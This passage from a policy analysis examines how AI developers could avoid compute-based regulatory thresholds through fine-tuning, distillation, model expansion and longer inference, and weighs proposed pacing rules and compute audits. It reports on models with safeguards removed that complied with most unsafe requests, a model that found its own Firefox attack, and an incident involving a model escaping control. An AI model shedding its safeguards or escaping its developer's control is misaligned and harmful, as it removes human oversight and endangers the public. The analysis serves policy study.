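That total is above the European systemic-risk threshold. Robinson was speaking informally and did not explain what the ratio included, so the true total could be lower. But Cursor was plainly not limiting its training to stay below a third. It had a commercial reason to start from Kimi, since doing so saved it the cost of a first training run.

Cursor did not name the Moonshot base model when it launched Composer 2, and a user worked it out from a model identifier. To apply the one-third rule, a regulator has to know which model a product was built on, and the developer of a closed product might not disclose this.

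More builders will probably reach the line as they spend more on reinforcement learning. The Commission might also change the 10^25 threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, a model like Composer 2 would fall back below it.

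### Removing safeguards takes far less compute

The one-third rule assumes that large changes to a model take a lot of compute, which is fair for general ability but much less so for particular skills or for a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. Pistillo and Villalobos show that three families of models improved clearly on tests after fine-tuning with less than a tenth of the original compute. One was fine-tuned only on mathematics. They also cite a warning that some methods produce drastic gains with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

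Removing a model's refusals can take even less compute, because the model doesn't need to learn anything new. The practice is common. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Most had nothing to do with safeguards, but in 2025 the researcher Bahrad Sokhansanj identified more than 8,000 repositories on the platform whose makers had weakened or removed a model's safeguards. Sokhansanj tested 20 of these modified models, which complied with about 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for unmodified models. Some with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as others with 70 billion.

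These figures measure how widely modified models spread and how often they comply with harmful requests, not how much harm they do. A model that agrees to help with a crime may give advice that is useless or that a search engine would also provide. Download counts are a weak measure of harm because they include researchers and hobbyists. The harm depends mainly on what the original model could do, which is limited for most of the small models that people modify. The potential harm would be much greater from modifying GLM-5.3, which found its own way to attack Firefox in Epoch AI's tests.

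The compute thresholds do little about any of this, and people who remove safeguards don't need to avoid them. A modifier who uses 0.01% of the original compute is more than 3,000 times below the European threshold of one-third. The Commission justifies that threshold partly on the grounds that the provider of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee the effect of a very large modification, which suggests that the original provider should plan for small ones. But only providers of systemic-risk models have to assess such risks, so nobody has to if the original model took less than 10^25 operations and the Commission has not designated it as posing systemic risk.

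### Distillation on an industrial scale

A distilled model, or "student", benefits from the compute that went into its stronger "teacher", but that compute does not appear in the student's total.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut training compute by up to about tenfold. That is probably too high for typical distillation, because the estimate rests largely on how much smaller students are than their teachers, and smaller students are often somewhat weaker. In the one direct comparison they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. They found larger reductions in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a student that practised a task with help from expert teachers took about a tenth of the steps to match a model trained from scratch, then did 42% better.

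A developer could avoid a threshold through distillation, by training a large teacher in private and selling only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos call this an "incognito" teacher. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's guide by Harned, describes the same tactic. The Commission's later guidelines leave much of this gap open, because a student's total need not include the compute used to train its teacher. The developer must count the compute spent on generating private training data, including data it throws away. It can leave out the compute spent on generating publicly accessible data, so a company could lower its total by publishing the data, although its rivals could then use it too.

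Harned doubted that the manoeuvre would succeed, since the AI Act also covers models whose capabilities match the most advanced ones, whatever their compute. This is right in principle, but under the guidelines only compute obliges a provider to notify the Commission. If a student is below the threshold, the Commission has to identify it without being notified. California's law is harder to avoid this way, because a company that trains a teacher above 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer even if it never releases that model.

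No company is known to have hidden a teacher model for this purpose. Even if Nesov is right that Opus 4.8 learned partly from Mythos, Anthropic sells Mythos to approved customers, so Mythos is not hidden.

The main disputes of 2026 were about companies distilling from their competitors. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

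In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September, it had identified five campaigns with almost 200 million exchanges and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba (Begeek, *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude*, 2026). The June and September totals should not be added, because the September figures may include activity already counted in June.

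American agencies, including the National Security Agency, also accused six Chinese companies of model distillation in an advisory on September 8, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

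Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Anthropic calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and says that leading developers routinely distil their own models. Fortune (2026) found the line between theft and standard practice hard to draw. Tian's reply does not address Anthropic's complaint, which is about fake accounts, its terms of service and its ban on access from China.

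How much the students gained is unknown. EconoTimes points out that neither Anthropic's figures nor the agencies' advisory measures how important distillation is to China's AI industry. But a rough calculation shows how little it would add to a student's counted compute. Suppose that each of the 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, about 300 billion in total, and that Alibaba used them all to train a model with 40 billion active parameters:

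6 x 40 billion x 300 billion ≈ 7.2 x 10^22 FLOP

The compute used to generate the answers would also count in Europe, since the data is private. If the teacher had 100 billion active parameters, this would take about 6 x 10^22 operations. The two together come to 1.3% of the European threshold, or 13% if the exchanges were ten times longer. This total excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which might be 5 x 10^25 operations or more.

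Distillation on this scale could therefore weaken compute thresholds considerably. But according to Anthropic, the accused companies used it to save time and money. It is especially useful to Chinese developers, who are short of chips. If the accusations are true, the companies broke Anthropic's access rules on purpose, but falling outside the AI thresholds was a side effect.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering every student model whose teacher is above the threshold. A regulator could apply this rule to a company that distils its own models, because the company has records of both the teacher and the student. The rule would be much harder to apply to a company that denies having used the teacher.

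### Expanding and merging models

Model expansion copies a trained model's parameters into part of a larger one, which then learns faster than a model trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos collected examples of savings in training compute that range from 20% to 76%, and their main example is about 50%. At 50%, a developer could use 7.5 x 10^24 operations to build a model that would otherwise have needed 1.5 x 10^25.

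The guidelines require the developer to include the compute used to train the smaller model, so splitting the work into two stages doesn't lower the total. But they count only the operations actually performed, so the compute that expansion saves is left out, as it would be with any other improvement in training efficiency.

There is no known case of a developer expanding a model to stay below a threshold. Most of the results come from small research models such as BERT, a language model from 2018, and the savings may not be as large near 10^25 operations. A developer that could halve its compute would want to do so anyway, because at the prices used earlier, the method would save $15 million on a run of 1.5 x 10^25 operations, compared with about $2 million in compliance costs.

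Builders can also combine finished models. Merging blends the parameters of several models into one, and the guidelines add up the compute behind all of them. Another method, mixture of agents, keeps the models separate and has each one improve on the others' answers. Harned describes a system of six open models that beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of how well a model follows instructions. No model in the system was above 10^26 operations, and it is unclear whether a regulator would treat the six as one. That result is from 2024 and covers one automatically graded test, so it does not show that a group of weak models can match a strong one on dangerous tasks.

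### Does longer thinking make the thresholds obsolete?

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the broadest argument against training thresholds. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for how much a model gains when it computes for longer on each answer:

effective training compute = actual training compute x (increase in inference)^0.7

A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times its normal inference compute performs like one trained with about 6 x 10^26, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Its training compute would be far below both the European and the Californian thresholds, but it would perform like a model above both. By the same formula, DeepSeek-V3 would need about five times its normal inference compute to match a model trained with 10^25 operations, and about 130 times to match one trained with 10^26.

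*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them counts inference compute. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look.

The usual reply is that the gains level off. Ord accepts that many methods reach a plateau beyond which more computing doesn't help, and that raising the plateau takes real research. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that general ability stops improving after 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of computing, but that mathematics and programming keep improving up to 100,000 to a million times. In those two fields, as in hacking, a computer can often check which of many attempts is right.

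The evidence so far mostly favours Ord on the plateau. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 reasoning model used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, without its performance levelling off. These are different models, so some of the improvement may have come from better training. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on seven models that had attempted its simulated 32-step network attack. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and the person running the model needed no special skill.

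But the same tests show that extra inference is a poor substitute for a better model. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. If GPT-4o had gained the full 59% from ten times as many tokens, it would still have completed fewer than three. Under Ord's formula, a tenfold increase in inference would be equivalent to about five times the training compute, but the formula doesn't account for better training methods, which explain much of the progress between those two models. Developers also have to train a model to use a long period of reasoning.

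The cost of inference gives companies another reason not to substitute it for training compute. Suppose a developer could train a model with 10^25 operations, or with 3.3 x 10^24 and five times the inference. At $20 million per 10^25 operations, the smaller run saves about $13 million in training costs and $2 million in compliance costs, but the company pays more for inference every time a customer asks a question. Without the law, the smaller run would be cheaper overall only if the normal cost of serving customers over the model's life were below about $3.5 million. With the law, that figure rises to about $4 million. The threshold would therefore change the decision only for a company whose normal serving cost fell between those two figures, and any popular model costs far more than that to serve.

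The economics are different for an attacker, who may need only one success. A long attempt at the simulated network attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 130 times that is about $155. Ord points out that high inference costs make open-weight models less attractive to ordinary users, but $155 would not deter a serious criminal.

Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would cover DeepSeek-R1 and most of the strong Chinese models, but it would make the rule more complicated. Counting inference compute would be harder, because the total would depend on how each person used the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it for a week is a user rather than a developer, and so has no duties under these laws, however much compute the model uses.

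## Would stricter duties make avoidance worthwhile?

Most of the duties described so far require documents, tests and reports, and cost a covered company a few million dollars. A rule that can stop a company from selling a model, or from training the next one, could cost hundreds of millions. Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist and several independent researchers proposed such rules in 2026. None of these proposals is law yet, so evidence on how companies would respond comes mostly from calculations and from other industries.

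### What a blocked or delayed release would cost

The earlier calculation compared the cost of the duties with the profit a company gives up by training a smaller model. Take a threshold of 10^25 operations, where a training run costs about $20 million and the basic duties cost $2 million. Suppose a small company expects its next model to earn $100 million in its first year, and a large company expects $2 billion. Models go out of date quickly, so a company that releases late loses those early sales for good.

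| Duties above the threshold | Cost to the small company | Largest run it would cut to 10^25 | Cost to the large company | Largest run it would cut to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and tests | $2 million | 1.5 x 10^25 | $2 million | 1.5 x 10^25 |
| The same, plus a 1% chance of losing the year's profit | $3 million | 1.6 x 10^25 | $22 million | 2.8 x 10^25 |
| The same documents and tests, plus a certain 60-day delay | $18 million | 2.6 x 10^25 | $331 million | 1.1 x 10^26 |

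A small risk of a block makes little difference. It costs the large company more, but a company with a $2 billion model would normally train well above 2.8 x 10^25. A guaranteed delay matters much more. With a 60-day wait before every release, even a company that wanted a run of 10^26 would save money by stopping at 10^25. Cutting a run as large as Grok 4's, at 5 x 10^26, would still not be worthwhile, because the company would give up about $2.9 billion.

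The figures for the large company probably overstate its incentive to shrink its models. It would lose fewer customers during the 60-day delay if its rivals also had to wait, and it would lose more by shrinking its models if they didn't shrink theirs.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying the bill represents the framework Anthropic published in June. It treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models.

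According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The July attack on Hugging Face involved both an escape and a cyberattack, but the government would still have had to show that harm on this scale was imminent.

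To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal judge in Washington. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode points out that the draft does not mention the harm from leaving a dangerous model available.

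With so many conditions, the chance of a block is probably below the 1% in the table, so the draft gives companies little extra reason to shrink a training run. They could lighten their duties more easily by staying above the threshold and hiring a lenient evaluator. Independent evaluators would check each developer's models, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". If he is right, hiring a lenient one would cost a company almost nothing. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, also requires outside evaluators but sets standards for them.

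Some companies might even prefer to be covered, given the export-control order imposed on Anthropic in June. Under the draft, only Commerce could seek to suspend a model, and it would need a court order. Calvin thinks this would make models harder to block than under existing law. If the protection applied only to models above the threshold, a developer worried about sudden government orders would have a reason to cross it.

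The draft will change. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough". In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he also said that some newer ideas about slowing AI development were not ready to become legislation.

### Would a line at 10^25 burden start-ups?

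David Sacks objected to the compute threshold the day after the leak. In a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes, he added on November 30 that the costs would fall most heavily on smaller firms and independent developers, which would help established companies.

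Anthropic's June framework would exempt developers with less than $500 million a year in AI revenue and less than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. If the final bill keeps those thresholds, most start-ups and independent developers would have no duties under it. Sacks would have a strong case if compute were the only test, since a well-funded start-up can afford a $20 million training run. For a company just above the revenue threshold, duties costing $2 million would take about 0.4% of revenue.

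The long-term effect is harder to judge. Training gets cheaper every year and successful companies grow, so fixed thresholds will cover more companies, though one with $500 million in AI revenue is no longer a small business.

Anthropic's other reply, made by McCandlish, is that the lower threshold might affect its own models more than most developers'. This is good evidence that Anthropic isn't writing the rule to exempt itself. But it doesn't settle the argument about burden, because Anthropic can pay for evaluations far more easily than a company with a fortieth of its rivals' revenue.

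A lower threshold would also put more models in the range where avoiding it saves money. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 implies 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and 81 above 10^26. Suppose each group is spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a tenfold range. If duties cost $2 million, the developers of about 14 models would save money by staying below a 10^25 threshold, compared with about five at 10^26. If duties cost $18 million, as they do for the small company with a 60-day delay, the number at 10^25 would rise to about 35.

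The size tests would exempt the developers of many of these models. Those left would mostly be large companies with modest models, such as software firms that adapt a model for their own products. Cursor's Composer 2, at an estimated 1.2 x 10^25 operations or more, is about the right size, if the law counted the compute behind its base model. A company like this doesn't need the best general model, so it would lose less than a frontier developer by training a smaller one. A lower threshold would therefore give a new group of companies a reason to avoid it, but not the group Sacks is worried about. The companies in his group would gain nothing from shrinking one model if another of their models already made them covered developers.

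### Limits on how fast companies can advance

Other proposals aim at pacing, or deliberately delaying the date when AI reaches a given level of ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislation to include pacing and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

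The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has suggested much tighter limits. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models
- minimum shares of compute for customers (perhaps 70%) and for safety research (perhaps 25%)
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research
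- a ceiling on each company's risk, as judged by outside assessors

In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, then move much of it away from capability research. Its example company starts with 64% of its compute in capability research. In a shorter version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway burst of AI progress, by about a year.

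The table gives rough costs for a leading company. For the waiting period, it assumes that the new model would speed up research by 20%. For the limits on research compute, it assumes that the company wants to spend $1 billion on its next training run and has to shrink that run in proportion to its research budget. The profit given up is calculated with the same formula as before.

| Proposal | Limit | Rough cost |
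|---|---|---|
| Amodei's speed limit | 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next | 10 to 15 days of research progress per model |
| Dean and Larsen's cap | 15% of compute for capability research | $690 million on the planned run |
| Lifland and colleagues' minimum shares | 5% left for capability research | $1.6 billion on the planned run |

These costs are hundreds of times the estimate for today's paperwork. They account for the savings from a smaller run, but not the revenue from selling the spare compute or the damage from running fewer experiments. A company would lose much less if its rivals had to obey the same limit.

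A company's incentive to avoid a safety research requirement also depends on where the compute comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled an AI company that could free compute for extra safety research by serving customers less or by doing less capability research. In one scenario, full-speed development had a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Taking compute only from customers, and doing so early, cut that to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also reduced capability research lowered the risk by less than one further percentage point. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that a rule could reduce risk without slowing a company's capability research. A company that cared most about keeping its lead would have less reason to evade such a rule, though it would lose sales. The AI Futures Project's plans instead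 move compute from research to customers.

### What the 6% error means

A frontier company could not escape a 15% cap by making one training run slightly smaller, because the cap applies to all its compute. It would instead be tempted to count capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the boundary between the two is hard to define, and that accounts can become misleading even when nobody intends to lie.

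In Dean and Larsen's basic method, a company records every job that runs on its chips, sorts the jobs into categories and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor then checks the result. They conclude that this is "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to mislead the auditor. They think additional checks could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

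The 6% describes how far an audited account could be wrong, not how likely a company is to cheat or what proportion of companies would. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, a company reporting 15% for capability research might really be using 21%, which is two-fifths more than the cap allows but only a third of the 64% in the example. If it means 6% of the reported amount, the true figure would be at most about 16%. Either way, the cap would still force a large cut in research. But the 6% is an estimate by the people proposing the system, who say they are not very confident in any of the system's details, and nobody has tested it in a real audit of a company with something to hide.

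Penalties would have to rise too. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with disclosures under SB 53, where the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than the $690 million a company might give up by obeying the cap. They therefore want to move the disclosures into financial reports or a stronger law as soon as possible.

Lifland and colleagues propose avoiding part of the classification problem by requiring companies to publish almost all the code and results from their safety share. Auditors would then not need to decide what counts as safety research, because a company would gain little from hiding capability work where its competitors could read it.

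A waiting period would need similar accounts. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any limit on AI research by using unmonitored compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a rougher comparison on LessWrong, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer research caps to waiting periods but would ideally combine them. The cap would slow progress immediately, while the waiting period would have more effect in the long run.

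### Would a limit on pretraining push companies elsewhere?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on pretraining loss, which measures a model's prediction error. Developers would agree not to train a model with a loss below the limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This limit would account for better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses, because loss measures the result of pretraining and not the number of operations.

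A limit on pretraining loss would leave out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that developers would have an incentive to get more of their progress from reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example of how much the limit could miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Reinforcement learning was responsible for much of the difference.

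If a company shifted its effort in this way because of the limit, it would be arbitrage in the full sense, since the company would keep much of the benefit that the limit was supposed to delay. The shift could also make models less safe than continued pretraining would have. But it would be hard to identify, because developers were already rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning without such a limit.

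Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the measure, and that it may not always be clear what counts as gaming. They also think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, and that unused improvements would build up while the limit lasted, so progress could jump if a company broke the agreement or a rival stole its methods. They still support the proposal because they think competent auditors would probably notice the worst gaming and even a temporary slowdown would provide more time.

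### How companies have behaved under costly limits

These warnings about loss limits and research caps are predictions, because no law has yet imposed either on a developer.

The closest observed case is Nvidia's quick redesign of its chips for China, which shows that a company will change its product when a rule threatens a valuable market. But Nvidia's Chinese customers had no legal alternative, whereas an AI company's customers would have one.

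AI developers have also imposed expensive limits on themselves, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's training delays. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. These decisions show that leading companies will sometimes give up speed, but each company chose a limit it was willing to accept.

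The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is better evidence of how a company might respond to a duty it finds inconvenient, because OpenAI decided that the requirement did not apply, rather than shrinking or withholding the model.
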